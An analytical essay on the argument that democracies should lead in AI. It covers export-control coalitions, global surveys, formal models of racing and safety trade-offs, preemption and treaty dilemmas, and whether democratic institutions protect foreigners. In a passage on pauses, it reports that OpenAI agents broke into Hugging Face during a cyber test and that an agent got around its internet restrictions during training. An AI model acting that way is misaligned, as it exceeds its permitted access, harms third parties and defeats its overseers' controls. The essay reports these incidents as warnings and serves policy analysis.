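At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance warned that countries making AI deals with authoritarian regimes would be chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". PTI's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI* reports China's reply that nobody should draw ideological lines around AI. A more damaging reply is that the lines Washington itself draws aren't based on ideology.

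One can check this against cases where a country is democratic but not a close ally, or the reverse. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners buy advanced chips fairly freely and capped sales to most other countries. India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland were all in the capped group, even though they are democracies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

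The other mismatch appears in Pax Silica, which Washington launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* notes that Kazakhstan joined in June 2026. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar had joined in January, and none of the three is a democracy. The parts of the draft letter that Reuters quotes don't concern elections either. Under the letter's rule, Kazakhstan could remain a trusted partner by leaving the Shanghai organisation, while South Africa, a democracy, would have to leave that organisation before it could join Pax Silica.

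Advocates of democratic leadership can answer that democracies have often needed undemocratic allies, as Britain and the United States needed Stalin against Hitler. They can also point out that Pax Silica is a supply agreement and isn't presented as a club of democracies. Both answers are fair, but advocates who give them concede that the current American coalition isn't the one the moral argument describes. Amodei could, without contradicting himself, ask for a different coalition that admits countries based on how their governments treat their people.

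Anthropic conflates democratic leadership with American leadership in both its *2028* paper and its testimony. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, told a Senate committee that present decisions would determine whether advanced AI is built in democracies or in authoritarian states. He also complained that the Biden administration had not done enough to extend "America's lead".

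### What people think of American and Chinese power

Many of the governments making these objections don't hold free elections, so they may not speak for their people. That is a good reason to discount what they claim their people want, but not to ignore facts they point out, such as that chips can be withdrawn. The elected governments of Brazil, South Africa and Senegal make some of the same complaints. But elected governments don't all side with Beijing. India joined Pax Silica during its own summit and isn't on the Shanghai organisation's list of members.

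Surveys measure public opinion more directly, if roughly. The Pew Research Center questioned more than 28,000 people in early 2025. The Alliance of Democracies' Democracy Perception Index covered more than 111,000 people in 100 countries in April 2025. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people across Southeast Asia which power their region should side with if forced to choose.

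| Survey | Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025, median of 24 countries for the US and 25 for China | Favourable view | 49% | 36% |
| Pew 2025, median of 25 countries | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | 37% | 27% |
| Democracy Perception Index 2025, 100 countries | Positive minus negative views | −5 points | +14 points |
| ISEAS 2025, 2,023 professionals | Side with it if forced to choose | 52.3% | 47.7% |

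Pew and the Democracy Perception Index rank the two countries in opposite orders. The choice of countries surveyed probably explains much of this, because about two-thirds of Pew's are rich, while the Index includes many more poor ones. The Index's survey also took place just after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Such opinions can shift within months, so they are a poor basis for deciding who should hold lasting power.

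Pew's question about regulating AI is the most relevant to this dispute. More people trusted the United States than China to regulate AI, but the European Union ranked above both, with a median of 53% trusting it. The European Union has strict AI rules but no frontier AI company. People might trust it because it is democratic, because it regulates, or because it seems too weak in AI to threaten anyone. Only the first reason would support democratic leadership in general, and it wouldn't support American leadership in particular.

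A European Council on Foreign Relations survey of nearly 26,000 people in 21 countries, published in January 2026, found that 83% of South Africans and 72% of Brazilians expected China's global influence to grow over the next decade. They did not necessarily welcome that growth, but governments that share the expectation have a practical reason to join Beijing's organisation, whatever they think of its politics.

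The ISEAS averages hide large differences between neighbours. More than 70% of the Indonesians chose China, while more than 80% of the Filipinos chose the United States. Both countries elect their governments, so a general preference for democracy can't explain the gap. Religion and the war in Gaza probably influenced the Indonesian answers, while Chinese coastguard ships have spent years driving Filipino fishermen from waters that Filipinos consider their own.

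## The objection that the democracy-versus-autocracy framing drives the race

Some critics grant that a Chinese victory in AI would be far worse than an American one, but object that governments and companies acting on this belief will build the technology faster and less carefully, making it more likely that nobody will control it. Filipinos, for example, may be right to prefer American power to Chinese power and still have reason to fear the contest between them.

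### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

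A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, a μ of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 50%, and halving it again removes the risk. Adding teams raises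 the risk. With the same μ, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face an 80% chance of disaster.

Knowing the teams' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability and 67% when both teams know both. AI companies publish test scores for most new models, so the real contest is probably closer to the second case. In that case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader must be reckless enough that the runner-up would rather lose than take the even greater risks needed to overtake it. The more the runner-up hates losing, the more risk it will take to win, and the more risk the leader must take to stay ahead.

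The units are arbitrary, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The model shows only the direction of each factor's effect, and it leaves out agreements between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Indonesians would suffer from a disaster too, but the competing teams give no weight to their losses.

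### Enmity as the moral gap

This model represents the moral difference between democratic and autocratic dominance as enmity. An American who thinks a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe and an American one a blessing has an enmity close to 1, while someone who expects to be dominated either way has a lower enmity.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two countries each have a 0.5 chance of building the first powerful AI, and the AI has a 0.9 chance of being safe, whoever wins. If one country races, its chance of winning rises to 0.8, but the chance of safety falls to 0.8. Let e be the share of a safe AI's value that this country loses if its rival wins. The expected value to the country is then 0.9(1 − 0.5e) if it holds back and 0.8(1 − 0.2e) if it races, so racing is better only if e is above about 0.34.

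The rival can race too. Suppose that if both countries race, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of safety falls to 0.7. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the countries.

| Enmity | Neither races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

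A country does better by holding back when enmity is 0.2 and by racing when it is 0.5 or 1, whatever its rival does. At the two higher levels, both countries therefore race and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

If an Indonesian thinks a safe Chinese victory would be worth two-thirds as much as a safe American one, her enmity is about 0.33, just below the threshold. She would prefer an American victory but should still want the United States not to race.

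None of this shows that high enmity is mistaken, because a belief can be dangerous to act on even if it is true. If Amodei is right that a dictator with obedient machines could rule for centuries, a democratic victory would be vastly better than an autocratic one.

Someone can also hate the prospect of a Chinese victory and still oppose racing. In the example, even at an enmity of 1, racing alone stops being worthwhile if it cuts the chance of safety by more than three-eighths, from 0.9 to below about 0.56. Max Tegmark holds a view like this. In *The Hopium Wars*, he calls Amodei's proposed coalition a "suicide race" because he expects companies to learn how to build AGI before they learn how to control it, in which case both sides lose as soon as either finishes. He disagrees with Amodei about how much danger speed adds, though the two could agree completely about the Chinese Communist Party.

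Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes. Governments would keep AGI off the market until its makers could give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines must. He expects each country to adopt such rules in its own interest, as countries did with medicines. But while an unsafe Chinese medicine mostly harms people in China, an uncontrollable Chinese AI could also harm Americans, so American rules would protect Americans only if China had good rules too.

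### Who is racing

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking as if one were under way. A race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely, and talk of a race may help start one. The Cold War provides a precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States kept building missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union later built far more.

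In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says he thinks the story of a race for decisive advantage is largely false but could come true because people believe it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors on another paper, gives much of the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

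This is good evidence that Beijing has not been running a crash programme to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence that there is no race at all. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones. A country that only wants better models for its factories could still end up with very powerful AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. One American law could slow all of these companies at once, so that none lost ground to the others, whereas no single authority can slow both the United States and China. But the argument about China makes such a law harder to pass.

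Transformer gives several examples. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put the United States behind China. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

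But the moral contrast between democracy and autocracy explains only part of the race. Companies would compete for customers even if China were a democracy, and the Trump administration's plan for American dominance doesn't rest on that contrast. Nationalism and the profit motive can produce plenty of enmity without it.

### The security dilemma

The framing can also increase hostility in Beijing. Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma. One state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbour feels threatened and arms in response, and both end up less safe. The problem is especially bad when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains.

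The purpose of an AI system is harder to judge than that of most weapons. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) traces the rivalry partly to how hard it is to distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are being used to design medicines or plan cyberattacks, so a cautious government will assume the worst.

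Talk of democracy could reduce this uncertainty by reassuring the other side, but Amodei's seems more likely to alarm it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point to his hope that military superiority will bring democracies an "eternal 1991". To a Chinese official, 1991 is the year a ruling communist party lost power and its country broke apart. While a rival that only wants more influence threatens China's position in the world, one that promises to promote democracy threatens the Party's survival. The Party therefore has reason to regard an American victory as nearly the worst possible outcome.

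There is a little evidence that hostile language affects Chinese debates. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant at a meeting complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, but it is plausible, because officials who want to slow down will find it hard to persuade colleagues who believe a foreign power is about to use its faster AI progress against them.

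However, the security dilemma explains only rivalries in which each side mainly wants to be safe. If Beijing wants to take Taiwan whatever Washington says, reassurance would only make that easier.

### Why the winner might still lose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

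In that case, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, because its nuclear weapons might no longer deter an attack. It might strike American data centres with missiles or cyber weapons before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways around this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might try to hide its progress, but that would be very hard with a project that size. Or China might believe it could still win, but that would require a close race, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

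This argument is strongest against a lead large enough to be decisive. The more such a lead reassures Americans, the more it should frighten China. The argument is weaker while Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence soon, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent. Someone like Aschenbrenner might conclude from this that the United States should hurry, before those advisers change their minds.

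An American project that survived this danger might still lose control of the AI it built. To gain a decisive advantage, the project would have to pull ahead faster than rivals could copy its work. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a leap would leave engineers the least time to develop ways to control the AI.

Even a controlled AI might not leave Americans free. Whoever commanded a system that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat their own country's army too. That person might be a company boss, a project leader or part of the security services. A race would require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little chance to examine the safeguards. Katzke and Futerman think winning the race would probably undermine American democracy. They may be too confident, because the outcome would depend on how many people the AI would obey and which laws were in force by then.

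But even a moderate risk would weaken the case for racing. In the example above, someone with an enmity of 0.4 would find racing worthwhile. If she comes to believe that an American victory has a 30% chance of ending in an autocracy as bad as China's, she will value her own side's victory less, and the gap in value between the two sides' victories will shrink. Her enmity, recalculated on the same scale, falls to about 0.32, and racing is no longer worthwhile.

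### Whether both sides could stop

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ask when two countries could agree to go slowly. In their model, the country that builds AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either speeds up, both lose an amount c, which stands for the danger of catastrophe. A cautious country has a chance x of beating one that speeds up.

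Speeding up is always the better choice if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If x is 0.2, as in the earlier example, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, the threshold is 3. If the shared cost c is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and any promise to go slowly is likely to fail. If it is above 3, each country would prefer to go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same.

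Katzke and Futerman call the second situation a trust dilemma. They think it describes superintelligence because racing is so dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because they think racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model with a gloomier result, in which both sides race however large the catastrophe might be, because the risk is shared and so doesn't affect either side's choice. If a disaster would hurt China equally whether China or the United States caused it, fearing the disaster gives China no reason to let the United States go first. This reasoning is most convincing when each country expects the other to build the AI regardless. It doesn't show that either would refuse an agreement it could trust.

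Katzke and Futerman say that countries could trust a treaty even if inspections were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They overlook how bad it might be for a country to hold back alone. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing alone is worth 3, and a race between both is worth 1. If holding back alone is worth 0, the country should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that its rival will too. But if it thinks that falling behind would mean permanent tyranny, and rates that at −20, it needs to be at least 75% sure that its rival will hold back. So the belief that the other side's victory would be a catastrophe makes treaties harder to trust, even for people who also fear the race.

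Satellites can see the enormous data centres needed to train the largest models, which would help inspectors. Katzke and Futerman hope a treaty could cover only superintelligence and leave ordinary AI alone. That distinction looks harder to draw in 2026, since companies sell their most advanced general-purpose models to businesses. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed less computing power.

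Other countries could complicate any deal between the two leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including some projects that dismissed concerns about safety. Few of these projects could afford to train a frontier model today, but more could if training became cheaper.

Abraham and colleagues also studied countries that choose repeatedly until someone builds AGI. Agreement is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and cautious development brings good returns in the meantime. If they are right, governments that put off negotiating until AGI is close will be negotiating when agreement is hardest to reach.

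### Whether a large lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead gives the leader time to work on safety, which is a good reply to much of this objection. The Armstrong model supports his argument. In the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead allows twice as much safety if enmity stays the same.

Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but by the same formula, the United States gains nothing if the controls also double the enmity between the two countries. It also may not use its lead to work on safety at all.

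Critics writing in Lawfare add that rivals quickly copy and distil AI knowledge. This makes a long lead harder to keep, but it also reduces the disadvantage of slowing down. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones. If so, an American pause would slow them too.

In 2026, the United States led China in AI by roughly four to eight months. That February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the claim that close races discourage caution. But the pressure on Anthropic comes mostly from American companies, its closest competitors, so a longer lead over China wouldn't remove that pressure.

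Some leaders in the race did slow down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, the company paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Between these pauses, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber risk it calls critical.

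So a lead of some months was enough to allow pauses of some weeks, but it was accidents that prompted those pauses. Some dangerous systems may not give such an obvious warning.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may catch problems, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Amodei also still wanted to keep chips from China, so his plan would reduce the pressure between American companies but do little to reduce it between the United States and China.

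President Trump was less willing to slow down than some of the companies. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he made the vow on 29 September, days after saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". This counts against the view that the race is driven mainly by a moral contrast between democracy and autocracy, because a president can refuse to slow down simply because he wants his country to win.

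Yet his administration has also agreed to talk. In May, Transformer noted a report that Washington and Beijing were considering official discussions of AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

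An incident channel could be useful if an American company's agents ever broke into a Chinese network by accident, since Beijing might otherwise take the intrusion for an attack. But it doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's data centres, so each government still has to guess how fast the other is going.

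## Which democratic institutions restrain power, and for whom

An Indonesian would have more reason to want an American lead in AI if the institutions that protect Americans from their government also protected her. Some of them might, but they differ, and a court can help a foreigner in ways that an election can't. These institutions also depend on people to carry out orders, report abuses or refuse to take part, so each could work differently once AI does the work of officials and soldiers.

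### Elections

Elections restrain rulers by letting voters dismiss them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow use selectorate theory to explain how this changes rulers' behaviour in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume every leader wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a military dictatorship the coalition may be a few dozen generals, while an American president needs tens of millions of voters.

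Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a simplified model in which a leader has a fixed budget to spend on private rewards for supporters or on public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose the budget is 100 units. A dictator who needs ten supporters can pay them 10 each, but an elected leader who needs 1,000 can pay them only 0.1 each. If the same 100 units could buy clean water worth 1 unit to every inhabitant, the dictator's supporters would rather have the money, and the elected leader's supporters would rather have the water. With these numbers, clean water becomes the better way to win support once a leader needs more than 100 people, whether or not the leader is kind.

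A large selectorate with a small coalition is especially bad for the public. If a dictator picks ten supporters from a pool of thousands, each of them knows that a new ruler would probably pick somebody else. They will therefore stay loyal for smaller rewards, and the dictator can keep more for himself.

Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone challenged the book's statistical evidence for the theory in 2008. A reply defending the book accepted part of the criticism but maintained that the size of the coalition predicts the supply of public goods. Elected leaders also buy support from particular groups. American cotton subsidies, for example, help American growers and lower the price that West African growers receive.

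Under selectorate theory, an American president has little reason to protect foreigners, because they don't belong to the American selectorate. A policy that gives every American 1 unit wins the president the same support whether Indonesians lose nothing or 50 units each. Some public goods, such as vaccines, still reach foreigners, but others, such as cheap minerals, may come at their expense.

Belgian elections did nothing to protect the Congolese from King Leopold II. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where more and more men could vote. But he also personally owned the Congo until 1908, and to rule there he needed only a private army and a small circle of associates. His agents killed and mutilated people to make others collect rubber.

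The theory also suggests that democracies will often prefer to deal with foreign dictators. Suppose Washington wants a concession that would cost each of a country's 1,000 inhabitants 1 unit. A dictator with ten supporters can agree if Washington compensates those ten, which costs 10 units. If the country instead had an elected government that needed 501 votes, Washington would have to compensate 501 people, which would cost about fifty times as much.

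In *Intervention and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) compared countries' political development after foreign military intervention with an estimate of how they would have developed without it. They looked separately at interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations. Intervention generally improved democracy little or not at all, and often eroded it. By another estimate, democracy fell by about a third in the five years after Cold War interventions, whether the United States or the Soviet Union intervened.

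Countries that attract interventions are usually in trouble already, so these results depend heavily on estimates of what would have happened without intervention. Western Germany and Japan are among the exceptions. Still, the findings count strongly against expecting a dominant democracy to spread elections routinely.

If AI replaced soldiers, elected leaders would still need citizens' votes, so citizens would keep that protection as long as elections stayed honest. Foreigners would lose an indirect protection, because voters would have less reason to oppose wars they no longer had to fight in.

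### A free press

Voters can punish a government only for what they know about. The economist Amartya Sen gives the best-known example of what a free press and elections can do together, claiming in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

Sen argues that famine mostly kills poor people who can no longer afford food, so a government can save them by giving them paid work. This is easy enough that a government facing elections, opposition parties and critical newspapers will do it. China's government faced none of these in 1958–61. It left disastrous policies in place for three years, and nearly 30 million people died. India had its last famine in 1943, four years before independence.

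Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, offers the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 as a counterexample to Sen's claim. Sen's defenders can reply that this famine wasn't substantial, but the claim then depends on what counts as substantial. Malawi also had a famine in 2002, despite a free press, competing political institutions and a government that paid close attention to food supplies. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, attributes the famine mainly to worsening relations with foreign donors when a weak government especially needed them. These cases show that Sen's claim has exceptions, but the contrast between India and China still makes it likely that elections and newspapers reduce the risk of famine.

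For outsiders, the important word in Sen's claim is "independent". He counts the famines in Ireland and India "under alien rule" as consistent with it, although Britain had a parliament and newspapers during both. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a Crooked Timber blog post, cites Ireland to argue that a democracy can starve a group it doesn't care about. Ireland is an imperfect test because few people in Britain could vote in the 1840s, but it did elect about a hundred members of Parliament, who couldn't make the majority act. Malawi was a democracy in 2002, but its people depended on donors who answered to voters elsewhere.

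A country's press can inform people abroad, even though they can't vote there. One reply in the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that the world would be less likely to hear about AI accidents and reckless decisions if they happened in China, because the state controls the media there. Another commenter answered that leading AI laboratories publish little wherever they are. The first commenter seems right about what journalists are allowed to print, but journalists in any country can report only what they manage to find out about the laboratories.

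Exposure also doesn't guarantee a remedy for everyone. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about its worldwide surveillance. Two years later Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2022 the United States set up a special court to review complaints from Europeans, but not from Indonesians. The European Union's highest court had by then twice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' data to America, and Europe could threaten a great deal of American business. A democracy with a decisive advantage would have less to fear from such threats.

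Snowden could leak the documents because his job gave him access to them. If AI did such jobs, fewer people would see evidence of abuse and be troubled by it. AI systems might keep better records than people do, but journalists could use those records only if someone gave them access.

### Courts and rights

Courts are probably the democratic institution best suited to protecting outsiders, because a judge can rule in favour of someone who has no vote. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain owed human rights duties to Iraqi civilians whom its soldiers killed in Basra.

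Both courts relied on the government's local control. The United States ran Guantánamo completely, and Britain was responsible for security in Basra. American courts have given less protection to foreigners in their own countries. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico.

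American surveillance law gives people very different protection depending on their citizenship and location. Since 2008, intelligence agencies have been able to target foreigners abroad without the individual court order they would need to target an American, even though the same agency can use the same equipment on both.

AI could widen this gap, since a state that can cripple a country through its computer networks doesn't need to hold territory there. AI could also make officials more law-abiding, if engineers managed to build systems that refused illegal orders more reliably than people do. But even an AI that followed the law perfectly would protect foreigners only as far as the law did.

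### Divided powers

A president who needs a legislature's money can't fight for long without its consent. This restraint helped Cambodians in 1973, when Congress cut off funds for the American bombing of their country. The bombing stopped on 15 August, but by then it had gone on for more than four years.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end hostilities within sixty days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 President Obama's administration continued its air campaign in Libya beyond that limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. A future president could make the same argument about a much larger war if robots did the fighting.

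AI's speed would make the problem worse. Amodei asks readers to imagine an AI workforce that can take ten actions for every one people take. At that rate, a president could do twenty months of planning and action in sixty days. Legislators could use AI to keep up with the paperwork, but they would still have to persuade one another and vote.

Divided powers sometimes also work against outsiders. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so just over a third of senators can block a binding promise to protect foreigners.

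### Changing leaders and correcting mistakes

A party that expects to lose office someday has reason not to build tools that it would fear in its opponents' hands. If it spies on its opponents' messages, for example, they may do the same to it after winning an election. This protects foreigners much less, because their parties can't win office in the country that has the tools. Indonesians, for instance, have no party that could govern the United States.

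Changes of government can rid foreigners of a leader who treats them badly, but they can also end promises that foreigners rely on. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme, and a new president abandoned the deal in 2018. The promise of non-interference in China that Aschenbrenner proposes would face the same risk every four years.

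Another commenter in the forum discussion made a better argument for alternation, which is that the United States would get a couple of chances to change direction before anyone settled humanity's long-term future, while China might get none. This is an advantage if AI's most important effects unfold over a decade, but if the decisive period lasts only months, it may not include an election.

Regular elections and open criticism also help a country correct its mistakes, as Sen's comparison of India and China suggests. But American voters may overlook mistakes that hurt only foreigners, as Mill complained that English voters did when Britain ruled India. AI could detect such mistakes sooner, but the officials who received its reports would still answer to American voters.

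### Peace between democracies

An outsider might hope that democracies are more peaceful. Political scientists have found that two democracies rarely fight each other, a pattern they call the democratic peace. Hegre (2014) reviewed the research in *Democracy and Armed Conflict* and concluded that the finding largely holds up.

Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain away the peace between democracies. By their measure, this makes the link at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. The comparison draws on an argument from the 1950s. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a hormone that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common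 in smokers.

The peace between democracies probably isn't due to some other factor that happens to coincide with democracy, but it's still unclear which feature of democracies keeps the peace. According to selectorate theory, leaders who need many supporters fight especially hard because they can't easily buy back those supporters after a defeat. Two democracies would therefore each expect a hard fight and prefer to negotiate. Other scholars think democracies expect each other to compromise, or point out that many democracies were allies against the Soviet Union. Hegre thinks the most serious challenge to the claim that democracy causes peace is that earlier social and economic conditions may have produced both.

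The finding that democracies tend not to fight each other does not extend to their relations with other states. *Democratic Jihad?* (Gleditsch, Christiansen and Hegre, 2007) reports that democracies take part in wars as often as autocracies do and tend to win. Raknerud and Hegre (1997), in *The Hazard of War*, found that democracies' tendency to join one another's wars is much stronger than their tendency to avoid fighting each other. They think this explains why democracies go to war as often as autocracies. Research on military interventions between 1975 and 1996 also found no sign that democracies intervened less than other states.

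The democratic peace offers some protection to Indonesians, who elect their government, but none to people in China or Vietnam. Even the Indonesians' protection depends on why democracies avoid fighting each other. If they do so because democracies make formidable opponents, a decisive advantage in AI would remove that reason, but if they do so out of respect for elected governments, the peace might survive. The evidence can't show which explanation is right, because no democracy has ever had such an advantage over all the others. A democracy at peace with another could still spy on it, impose sanctions or support a coup.

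### When dissent at home has helped people abroad

People in relatively free countries have sometimes made large sacrifices for foreigners. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade, and Parliament banned it in 1807. Britain then used its naval supremacy to suppress other countries' slave trading. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of national income each year for sixty years.

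Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade is strong evidence for defenders of democratic leadership, because the Africans it helped had no votes in Britain and a weaker navy could not have done it. Britain wasn't yet a democracy, and it had been one of the largest slave-trading nations. But campaigners were able to petition its parliament and argue their case in its newspapers.

Dissent has also helped end colonial rule. In January 1961, after years of war and reports that French soldiers were torturing prisoners, about three-quarters of voters in a French referendum approved self-determination for Algeria. Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that democracies often fail to crush weaker opponents because enough of their educated citizens reject the brutality or the casualties. Portugal, then a dictatorship, kept fighting in Africa until its own officers overthrew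 the regime in 1974, and its African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

This comparison favours democracy, but both wars depended on human soldiers. French parents feared for their sons, and the Portuguese officers were tired of fighting. With a robot army, opponents of a war would have to rely much more on moral objections. The campaign against the slave trade shows that moral objections can be enough, though it took twenty years to win a ban.

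The people who build AI can also dissent. The forum discussion mentions Google employees who protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. Employees have this leverage only while their company needs them, and AI that writes its own successors would weaken it.

### What would show that a restraint protects outsiders

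A democracy may leave a foreign country alone because its institutions prevent abuse, because abuse would be too difficult or risky, or because it wants nothing there. A decisive advantage would make abuse much easier and safer for the democracy, so an outsider needs evidence about the institutions themselves. The most useful cases are those where a government wanted to harm foreigners and could have done so with little difficulty or risk, but an institution stopped it.

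| Institution | Evidence that it protects outsiders | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Leaders lose votes over harm to foreigners that cost voters nothing | Voters turn only against wars that cost them lives or money |
| Free press | Exposure ends abuse of people with no powerful ally | Reforms after a scandal cover only citizens |
| Courts | Judges stop an operation abroad and the government obeys | Judges refuse to hear foreigners' cases |
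| Divided powers | Legislators block a cheap and popular operation | Legislators act only after the public has turned against it |
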